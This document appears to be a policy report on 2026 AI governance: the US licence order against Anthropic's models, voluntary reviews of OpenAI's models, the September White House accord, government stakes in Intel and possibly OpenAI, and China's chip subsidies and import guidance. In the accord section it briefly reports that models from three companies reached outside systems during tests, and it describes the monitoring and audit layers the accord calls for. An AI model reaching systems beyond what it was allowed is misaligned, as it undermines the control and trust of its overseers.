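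A letter can be issued much faster than a rule, which matters when a dangerous model is already in public use and officials may not have months to draft general criteria. However, a letter to one company leaves its competitors free to sell models with the same abilities. When BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 chip by letter in 2025, it also wrote to AMD about the competing product. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control covering any model that has them. BIS could have done so after the first letter, once the immediate danger had passed.

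Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June. Legion, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that it claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond what the export control statute and other laws allow. Courts cannot review export decisions under the ordinary law on federal agencies, so arguing that the government lacked the power is more promising than arguing that it used the power unreasonably.

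The government withdrew the order a week later. Legion regained access, and there was no longer a ban for a judge to lift. The withdrawal left open whether using a model remotely counts as an export, and the Commerce Department did not have to give up its claim that it does.

### How OpenAI's models fared

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the president signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for AI developers to cooperate with the government on releasing frontier models. OpenAI followed this process for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted Anthropic's partners, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government what its new models could do. At the government's request, it would at first release them only to a few "trusted partners", and it had told officials who they were. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and expected a wider release within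 weeks. Mayer Brown quotes the announcement without naming the company.

OpenAI later submitted Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for its hacking abilities, to a voluntary government review. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. The framework for such reviews, which the White House does not plan to publish, allows officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

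| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence order | Request to stagger the release | Voluntary review |
| Timing | After launch | Before general release | Before release |
| Immediate effect | Nobody could use either model | A small group of partners had access | Officials could examine the model first |

Timing explains part of the difference. A company can delay an unreleased model without taking it away from anyone, but Fable already had customers. OpenAI may also have accepted a request because it had just watched Anthropic receive an order. A review is less voluntary when the government has shown what it can do to a company that hasn't had one. Altman noted that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

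By 26 June, both companies had released their most sensitive models only to limited groups whose members the government knew. The worst mismatch was in how the government treated Fable and GPT-5.5. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the government had switched off Fable while leaving an equally capable model on sale.

Officials might answer that the demonstration was worrying because of what else Fable could do, since a small gap in its safeguards might give an attacker abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. The government could have tested this by trying the technique on each company's best model and comparing how much further an attacker could get. It could then have published a summary of the results without explaining the method.

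Anthropic had also cooperated before its launch. It said that its own teams, the US government, the British institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Letting officials examine its model before release therefore does not fully explain why OpenAI was treated more gently.

OpenAI had a friendlier relationship with the department that had ordered Fable's shutdown. Lutnick interviewed Altman on stage at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where US officials were promoting American AI to commerce and technology ministers. A proposed government stake in OpenAI would also give officials a financial reason to favour it. The relationship and the proposed stake make the unpublished review framework harder to trust, though they don't prove that OpenAI received special treatment.

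### Security or retaliation

The suspicion of retaliation in June rests mainly on what happened in February. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had called Anthropic "woke" and "leftist", and Michael had also attacked the company in public. The letter came just after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. It gave no specifics and applied far beyond the countries whose spies officials feared.

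Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". He also found it absurd to keep the best models from Britain while favouring sales of advanced chips to China.

Considerable evidence supports the other side. Amazon earns money when its cloud customers use Claude, so it had a commercial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for a broad release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. There was also an alleged link to China, but The Next Web says its role in the decision is unclear.

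The government's later conduct fits a security motive better than a wish to ruin Anthropic. Officials restored Mythos to selected users within two weeks and dropped the whole order soon afterwards, once Anthropic had responded to the problem. They also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which a wish to punish Anthropic would not explain. The order came from the Commerce Department, while the February designation came from the Pentagon, so Lin's finding about Hegseth's motives is weak evidence about Lutnick's.

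A real security warning probably prompted the June order, but hostility towards Anthropic may have made officials quicker to act or less willing to call the company first. If the government orders the next rival model with a comparable weakness off the market on the same evidence, Anthropic's treatment will look like a harsh but general policy. If it quietly asks the developer for a fix instead, the suspicion of unequal treatment will be much stronger.

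The February measures are easier to judge. The Pentagon had a plausible reason to stop buying Claude, and it was entitled to prefer a supplier with fewer restrictions. But officials can hardly have believed that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its own software, because they kept negotiating with the company just after calling it an unacceptable threat, and by April other parts of the government were reportedly starting to use Mythos.

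### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Three of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the accord calls for four layers of control at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

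1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

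The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices, Mascellino reports. According to the accord, its measures might eventually become laws or regulations.

These commitments apply to the companies and do not change the government's discretion. The commerce secretary can still send a letter to a single developer on a Friday afternoon. The companies' standards may specify what controls developers need, but the accord does not set out when officials may block a model or how they should choose the partners who get it first. It also adds no new way for a company to appeal.

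Nobody will audit the officials, but the auditors who will check the developers could make official decisions easier to judge. If they tested every company's safeguards in the same way and published the results, a developer in Anthropic's position could show that a competitor's model had the same weakness. Under the accord, however, each auditor reports to the company's own board, so the companies would have to agree to publish the results.

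In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Only Congress can pass such a statute, and Altman told Axios that it had not set the basic framework he had expected after he first testified there in 2023.

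## Government shareholdings in chip and AI companies

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel, an American company that designs and manufactures processors. The government became Intel's largest shareholder while continuing to regulate Intel's customers and competitors. In 2026 OpenAI suggested giving the government 5% of its shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the shares of the largest AI companies. A government that regulates a whole industry and owns part of one company in it can make money by favouring that company.

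### How grants became Intel shares

The US government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already awarded to the company. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip production, the Biden administration had promised Intel grants for factories in four states and for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. About $8.9 billion was still unpaid, and the Trump administration agreed to release it in return for shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American financial regulator, sets out the terms.

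| Grant | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

President Trump wrote afterwards that the country had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. Richard Paisner, a shareholder suing Intel's directors and the Commerce Department, largely agrees, arguing in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) that Intel gave away the shares for money it had already earned or had a right to receive. But the factory grants depended on construction milestones. By the end of June 2025 Intel was waiting for only about $850 million that it had already earned, so most of the $5.7 billion was still conditional.

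The agreement released Intel from its obligations under the factory grants as far as the law allowed. It also cancelled the government's rights to reclaim, or share profits from, $2.2 billion it had already paid. The government got shares but gave up much of its contractual power to make Intel build the factories. It kept one safeguard, a five-year warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. While Intel's shares trade well above $20, the warrant makes selling the foundry expensive for Intel's other shareholders.

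The government's Intel shares carry votes, although OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CNBC they would not. The government must normally vote as Intel's board recommends, but it can vote freely on proposals that would breach the agreement or seriously harm its relationship with Intel. This protects the directors, because the government's 9.9% of the votes go to the board's side. If everyone votes, shareholders who want to replace the directors need about 55.5% of the remaining votes.

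Intel's directors had little room to refuse. On 7 August Trump had demanded that the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over ties to Chinese companies. Later that month David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). Shapiro accepted that the board could say no but warned of consequences he could not predict. According to the minutes, the directors found the proposed terms unattractive, and they approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won improvements, including immediate release of the grants.

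A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026. Paisner also argues that no law allows the government to acquire the shares. Intel had warned investors in its filing that a court might find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable".

Phillips (2026) calculates in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* that the government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion when the share price peaked on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. The November value was still 2.75 times the price in the agreement. The government's percentage stake has probably shrunk, since Intel (2026) agreed in August to sell 210.5 million new shares to other investors.

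These are paper gains. A large sale would lower the share price and suggest that Washington had lost confidence in Intel. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors, intending to rescue the company and leave. It sold its last shares about five years later, at a loss of roughly $10 billion. The Intel agreement barred any sale for a year but sets no date by which the government must sell.

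### Orders for Intel

Shapiro had advised Intel to consider the value of the administration's support, including help with customers, some of which officials were already providing. In summer 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was lobbying against a planned 100% tariff on imported chips. 龙, in *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出*, a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Trump and Lutnick used the talks to ask Cook to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. Apple won an exemption after promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars more in America. In June 2026 Trump announced that Apple would work with Intel, according to Mion (2026), in *Apple to work with Intel on US chip design and production*.

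Lutnick also called Elon Musk and other technology leaders to ask them to consider Intel for future chip orders, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. In April 2026, Musk's company SpaceX said Intel would join its chip factory project.

Some of these customers and investors had their own reasons for dealing with Intel. *Trump Personally Brokered the Apple-Intel Deal* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Apple and Intel had been negotiating for over a year by May 2026. Their talks therefore began before the government owned any shares. Apple was also struggling to meet demand for some of its computers. The Japanese group SoftBank agreed to invest $2 billion four days before the government's deal (Intel, 2025).

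Nvidia's motives are harder to judge. In September 2025 it agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and buy custom processors from it. Nvidia needs export licences from the Commerce Department, which had just become Intel's largest shareholder, so investing in Intel was a good way to please the department. The investment was also very profitable for a time.

Officials had a security reason to want Intel to succeed, because America depends heavily on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. They were also pressing Apple to use Intel around the time they negotiated the stake, so ownership cannot fully explain the pressure. However, asking Apple to use any advanced factory in America would also have brought production home, and TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in American plants. The government became Intel's patron by asking for it by name. Officials could reply that a Taiwanese company's American factories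 still depend on Taiwan for research and management, but that only justifies having one American supplier and does not justify using a tariff to find it customers.

The government also knows more than an ordinary shareholder. Intel said the government would have no board seat or information rights, yet Tan reportedly visits Commerce Department officials about once a month and keeps Lutnick informed about customers. Intel's finance chief briefs the department's senior chip official every quarter. The same department decides export licences for Intel's competitors Nvidia and AMD. None of these reports says that the department has used a licence to help Intel, but a competitor would find it hard to check whether it had.

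The support has kept factories going. Intel's executives said they would have had to cut investment sharply without money from the government, Nvidia and SoftBank. Intel's foundry business still lost $10.4 billion over four quarters. Part of the rise in Intel's share price may reflect orders that officials helped to arrange, so the rise does not prove that they invested well.

### Proposals for AI developers

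Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations counted about 30 investments, worth $26.7 billion, that the administration announced between January 2025 and summer 2026. Some are in mining, nuclear and quantum computing companies. In *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Lincicome (2026) calls them an "expansive, risky portfolio".

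Hillman told Patterson and Mallaby that most of these deals are justified because the industry is strategically important and private investors will not supply enough money. OpenAI easily meets the first condition. The second is much harder to argue, because OpenAI has raised very large sums privately and competes with several other American companies.

Three proposals for AI developers emerged within a few months:

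- In April OpenAI's Sam Altman outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in AI-driven growth. The company later suggested giving the government 5% of its shares, and hoped that competitors would do the same.
- On 2 June Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans.
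- On 5 June Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* describes his version as voluntary.

At a valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. A 50% stake would be worth $426 billion. The Alaska Permanent Fund is one model for sharing the money. It invests the state's oil royalties and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 a person last year. Alaska created the fund in 1976 and made the first payment six years later. If a fund holding 5% of OpenAI paid out 4% of its value each year, each American would get about $5 a year.

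OpenAI is the only developer known to have offered shares, and a person familiar with its talks called them very preliminary. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports no such offer from Anthropic, xAI, Google or Meta, though Anthropic has supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before AI disrupts their jobs.

Some doubt that OpenAI is mainly thinking of the public. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the idea looked like a "political move" to win favour. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants to show future shareholders that Washington will help OpenAI find business, as it did for Intel. Hillman has called the idea political insurance.

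Congress would have to pass Sanders's bill, and would probably have to approve a government stake in OpenAI too. The government got its Intel shares by converting grants that Congress had already funded, but OpenAI has no similar grant to convert. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would set rules for government shareholdings and give legal backing to existing ones. If the court accepts Paisner's argument that officials lacked authority even for the Intel deal, the need for such a law will be much clearer.

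Intel has also become a less persuasive example in favour of the idea since July. When Axios reported on OpenAI's offer, Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% since the government's deal. By 6 November they were 175% above the price in the agreement and 60% below their June peak.

### A release decision and a 5% stake

The government reviews some frontier models before their release, so a stake in OpenAI would give it a financial interest in the result. At a company valuation of $852 billion, a 5% government stake would lose about $4.3 billion if delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, and gain the same amount if approving the model raised it by 10%.

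The official who makes the decision would not personally gain or lose any of this money, which is less than 0.1% of annual federal spending. The Treasury already has a larger interest in OpenAI through tax. If the company's value equals its expected profits after a 21% corporation tax, the expected tax is worth about $226 billion (852 × 21 ÷ 79). A 10% fall in the company's value would cost the Treasury about $23 billion in expected tax, more than five times the loss on the shares.

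A stake may still influence officials, because a share price is public and changes daily, while nobody publishes how one licensing decision affects future tax receipts. Trump has a political interest in Intel's share price because he has boasted about the government's holding, telling CNBC in July, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months."

The value of the stake also depends on which company succeeds. If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, the Treasury can tax Anthropic's profits instead, but its OpenAI shares still lose value. The table assumes that OpenAI's rivals are together worth $2 trillion, that delaying one company costs it $85 billion, of which $60 billion goes to the other side, and that delaying everyone reduces all values by 10%.

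| Decision | OpenAI's value | Rivals' combined value | Government owns 5% of OpenAI | Government owns 5% of every developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay OpenAI's model | −$85 billion | +$60 billion | −$4.3 billion | −$1.3 billion |
| Delay a rival's model | +$60 billion | −$85 billion | +$3.0 billion | −$1.3 billion |
| Delay every model | −$85 billion | −$200 billion | −$4.3 billion | −$14.3 billion |

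A government that owned only OpenAI shares would profit from delaying a rival. Even if officials ignored this, the rival would have good reason to doubt their explanation for the delay. If the US government had owned part of OpenAI in June 2026, Anthropic could have pointed to that holding when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models and left OpenAI's on sale.

An owner has some reason to be careful, because a disastrous release could destroy far more than 10% of a company's value. But a share price reflects only the losses that shareholders expect to bear. If criminals used a model to attack hospitals, OpenAI might pay damages and lose customers, while the hospitals and their patients bore the rest of the losses.

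### Ownership or tax

The argument for public shareholdings starts from the possibility that AI will move income from workers to the owners of machines. Mallaby notes that the richest 1% of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half own only about 2.5%. If AI replaces much human labour, people without shares could lose their wages and get none of the profits.

Hillman also argues that taxpayers who bear the risk of supporting a company should share in its success. The government made a profit on warrants it received when it rescued the carmaker Chrysler in 1980. This argument fits Intel better than OpenAI, which is not offering its shares in return for a rescue or a grant.

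Critics answer that the government could tax the companies instead. Axios mentions a levy on pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A tax can apply to every company at the same rate and does not leave officials holding one company's shares. It still gives officials an interest in the industry's growth, as the calculation above shows.

Government shareholdings have an advantage over a profits tax when a company becomes valuable long before it becomes profitable. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. A tax on its profits might collect nothing for years, but if the government held shares, the public would gain as soon as the price rose and lose when it fell. A tax on tokens would raise money sooner than a profits tax, but it would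 increase the cost of useful work.

Sanders's bill is a tax that would create public ownership. A government that wanted the revenue without the conflict of interest could take shares as tax and sell them on a fixed timetable, although the public would then miss any rise in their value after the sale.

### Separating the owner from the regulator

Non-voting shares would stop the government from choosing directors or, as at Intel, protecting the existing ones, but would not change its financial interest. Officials also have stronger ways to influence a company than a shareholder vote, as Cook found when he wanted relief from a tariff. Sanders would give the public votes and board seats so that it could influence the companies, perhaps by making them accept lower profits for the sake of safety or jobs. David Sacks, who had recently left as Trump's AI czar but still advised the White House,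 objected that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control.

Equal stakes in all rivals would remove most of the government's reason to favour one of them. In the table, the government loses the same $1.3 billion whichever company it delays. But its loss from delaying all of them rises from $4.3 billion to $14.3 billion, so it has more reason to resist a safety rule for the whole industry. New companies would be at a disadvantage until the government owned part of them too. Equal stakes are also hard to define, since 5% of Google would mostly be a share of its advertising business.

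An independent fund could keep ministers out of decisions about individual shareholdings. Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund under a published mandate from the finance ministry, and Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, publishes annual reports. Hillman suggests a fund "somewhat insulated from politics" could also occasionally sell stakes without alarming investors, though he admits this insulation may be too much to ask.

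Norway's fund avoids the worst of the conflict between owning companies and regulating them because it invests only abroad, where Norwegian regulators do not supervise its companies. An American AI fund would own companies that American regulators supervise. Its managers could spread the risk by selling AI shares and buying a broad mix of other investments, but each sale would reduce the claim on AI profits that the fund was created to hold. If the fund paid dividends to every household, strict safety decisions could become unpopular with voters, whoever managed the shares.

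The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, advises governments to separate their role as owners from their role as market regulators. The guidance is mainly for state-controlled companies, which Intel is not, but the same problem arises because Lutnick's department holds the Intel shares, licenses the exports of Intel's competitors and looks for ways to strengthen Intel's business. Moving the shares to an agency with no power over chips would be a fairly simple improvement, though the president could still put pressure on that agency, as he could on an independent licensing agency. Officials could also publish their contacts with Intel's potential customers.

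All of these arrangements leave the government with an interest in the American industry as a whole. A fund with equal stakes in every American developer would gain if Washington refused chips to a promising French or Indian competitor. Holding shares in foreign developers as well would weaken that motive, but Congress would have to let the fund invest in companies the government wants to beat.

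## China's support for its own chips and models

Chinese state bodies own shares in AI and chip companies, pay part of companies' bills for computing time and electricity, and tell them which chips to buy. These policies sometimes conflict. An order that gives Huawei more customers may leave a Chinese model developer with worse chips than it would have chosen.

### Money, vouchers and cheap power

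In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named four companies to a "national team" for AI and assigned each a field: self-driving cars for Baidu, city management for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. It added SenseTime in 2018 and ten more companies, including Huawei, in 2019. Each company had to build a platform with tools that smaller companies could use.

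Much more money went to chipmakers. The national chip fund, or Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024, largely from the finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned companies. It buys shares in chip factories, designers and equipment makers, so its managers choose companies one at a time. Data-centre projects have received over $100 billion in state funding since 2021, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today.

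City governments help smaller companies with computing vouchers, which refund part of the cost of renting compute. Measures that Shenzhen adopted in December 2024 allow the city to spend up to 500 million yuan a year on them. The city refunds up to half the cost of a contract for training a large model, or 60% if the customer is a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan. If every recipient claimed the maximum, the annual budget would cover 50 recipients. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for similar vouchers in 2025.

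*China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root* describes electricity discounts of up to 50% for companies that bought chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, because those chips need more power for the same work. Halving the price of electricity compensates a company if its chips use twice as much, but it doesn't make up for slower training or the months that engineers may spend rewriting software made for Nvidia's chips.

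The government also plans where computing centres go. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project, launched in 2022, designated eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Land and power are cheaper in the west, so planners want work that can tolerate a delay, such as storing data or training models, to move there from the crowded east. In late 2023 they set a target for the hubs to provide at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. Fast connections between centres let customers rent spare capacity far away. But scattered sites cannot easily be combined into one large machine, particularly when their chips come from different makers and need different software.

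### Guidance against Nvidia

Chinese officials have also pressured buyers directly. In August 2025, soon after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, they sent companies notices discouraging its use. They discouraged it most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

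That autumn regulators ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Owners of sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide about more advanced projects case by case. Free Malaysia Today reports that most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, so the order could affect much of the private sector. One private company had to suspend a project in the north-west because it had planned to use Nvidia chips. By December the industry ministry had also added Huawei and Cambricon chips to a buying guide for state agencies, state-owned companies, schools and hospitals, according to Cryptocap's *China formally directs public institutions to only use domestic AI chips* (2025).

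Policy on the more powerful H200 changed within weeks. Customs halted imports in January 2026, and one person briefed on the officials' instructions called them "basically a ban for now", according to The American Bazaar. Later that month the government approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, while other companies waited for approval. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent* reports that officials had not settled the conditions. One source called the licences too restrictive and said approved customers were not yet placing orders.

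By September officials were preparing to allow purchases of another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that Chinese companies have since ordered in the millions. The industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many they wanted and what for, according to *中, 엔비디아 신형 AI칩 구매 허용 방침* (정, 2026). Huawei had recently said that it could not meet demand even within China.

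Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, had described this approach a year earlier. In comments quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2025), he suggested that Beijing was using uncertainty to create a "captive market" large enough to absorb Huawei's output, while still letting companies buy H20s to meet the rest of their needs. Suppose Chinese companies want a million chips and domestic factories can make 600,000. If officials allow 400,000 imports, the domestic makers sell everything they produce, even if every buyer would have preferred Nvidia.

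Import permission is valuable. By late October, unlicensed buyers on the mainland were paying more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s. If a company with permission could still pay the previous autumn's price of about 2 million, it would save about 5 billion yuan on 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers. That is ten times Shenzhen's yearly budget for vouchers.

Beijing has security as well as commercial reasons for this policy. Foreign chips might contain hidden weaknesses, and Washington can stop their supply. These are strong arguments for using domestic chips in government and military work. They also partly support the July 2026 guidance that companies should train models on a limited number of H200s but run them on Chinese chips, since a service used by millions of people should not depend on a supplier that may have to withdraw.

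Officials have also used the restrictions to help domestic chipmakers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland for this purpose. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick likewise said Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its chip industry and avoid dependence on America. Lutnick's department wanted the sales to go ahead, but his account matches what Chinese regulators told companies.

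### What model developers pay

According to Advisor Perspectives, Biden administration officials estimated that losing the H20 would make running advanced models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies. The officials were considering an American ban, but a company that gives up the chip on Beijing's orders also faces higher costs. The estimate is now old, and Chinese chips have improved. Alibaba said in September 2026 that its Zhenwu V900 was the most powerful AI chip in China.

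Training is harder to move to Chinese chips than running a finished model. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. Huawei had sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 Chinese alternatives still could not match some of the capabilities of Nvidia's H200, and that Nvidia's software made the H200 particularly useful for training.

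US policy also appears to be responsible for some of the delays. The developer Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its rival Moonshot AI has warned that the time between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) links both problems to Washington's November rule on renting chips abroad. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also blamed the rule for probable delays to his company's next models.

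Beijing could have eased the chip shortage for mainland developers by letting in the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong. Washington had already licensed H200 sales, so developers were short of these chips mainly because Beijing blocked imports of them.

The November rule also strengthened Beijing's case for self-sufficiency. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may now move up to half of its budget for Nvidia's chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews. Tencent might have had fewer domestic suppliers to choose from if Beijing had not spent years finding customers for Huawei and Cambricon. But these suppliers may not have enough to sell, because Washington has limited the equipment available to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. Three people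 familiar with the matter expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

Restrictions on Nvidia chips make AI models more expensive, but the largest developers can recover some of the cost because the restrictions also bring more work to the chip businesses they own or back. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit T-Head, ByteDance is developing its own processors, and Tencent backs the chipmaker Enflame. Moonshot only develops models, so it cannot offset the cost this way.

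### DeepSeek before and after its success

DeepSeek's rise did not depend on being named a national champion. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the American export controls of 2022. The ministry also left ByteDance, already a large company, off the national team, but it could not have chosen DeepSeek or Moonshot because they did not yet exist. The ministry's list shows how quickly a selection of champions can go out of date, rather than poor judgment of the companies that existed at the time.

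DeepSeek drew officials' attention after it released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed close to the best American models at a much lower price. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang that month and attended a meeting between President Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs in February. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely.

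A year later, DeepSeek was getting similar access to chips as companies many times its size. It was the fourth company that the industry and commerce ministries cleared to buy H200s in January 2026, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was deciding the conditions of the approval.

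The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's second funding round in October 2026. The table uses figures that Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology outlet, took from that report.

| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| The battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
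| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| All state investors | About 1 (2%) | About 28 (27%) |
| Total | About 50 | 105.5 |

The state supplied 2% of the money raised in DeepSeek's first round, 27% in the second and about 19% across both. These percentages do not mean that the state owns 27% of the company. The total for the first round is inferred from these shares. On these figures, the national AI fund supplied practically all the state money in the first round. In the second, China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan.

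DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through, partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising. Beijing's import restrictions probably contributed to that rise, so the state may have increased DeepSeek's need for money before state-owned companies supplied some of it.

Investing in a company only after it succeeds avoids much of the guesswork that made Krugman doubtful about picking winners. But the state now has an interest in DeepSeek's profits while its ministries decide how many foreign chips DeepSeek's rivals may buy. Washington has a similar conflict over Intel. The state-owned chipmaker SMIC is also an investor, so one of DeepSeek's shareholders earns money when developers choose Chinese chips. DeepSeek may now find it harder to complain about those chips in public.

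### What other countries have received

Chinese leaders present their AI policy to other countries as a public good. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Li Qiang warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. According to Fudan University, Li formally proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization there, and the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan calls for countries to build more data centres and computing capacity, and to help developing countries gain real access to AI.

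Twenty-nine countries founded the organisation a year later, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the United Nations Charter, although it is outside the UN system. Its headquarters are in Shanghai. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* notes that any sovereign state may join, which makes it more open than America's ranking of countries for chip exports.

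Members of China's AI governing body have received little from it so far. At the 2026 conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight per country if China divides them evenly among about 130 developing countries. Training can still be valuable to a small ministry with few AI specialists, because a government needs people who understand AI systems to regulate or buy them.

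The pledge does not include chips, which many of these countries lack most. Huawei could hardly supply many chips abroad while it was unable to meet demand at home. Two founding members, Brazil and Indonesia, are also among the five countries for which the United States introduced new licence requirements in November 2026. Membership does not give their data-centre companies an obvious substitute for Nvidia's chips.

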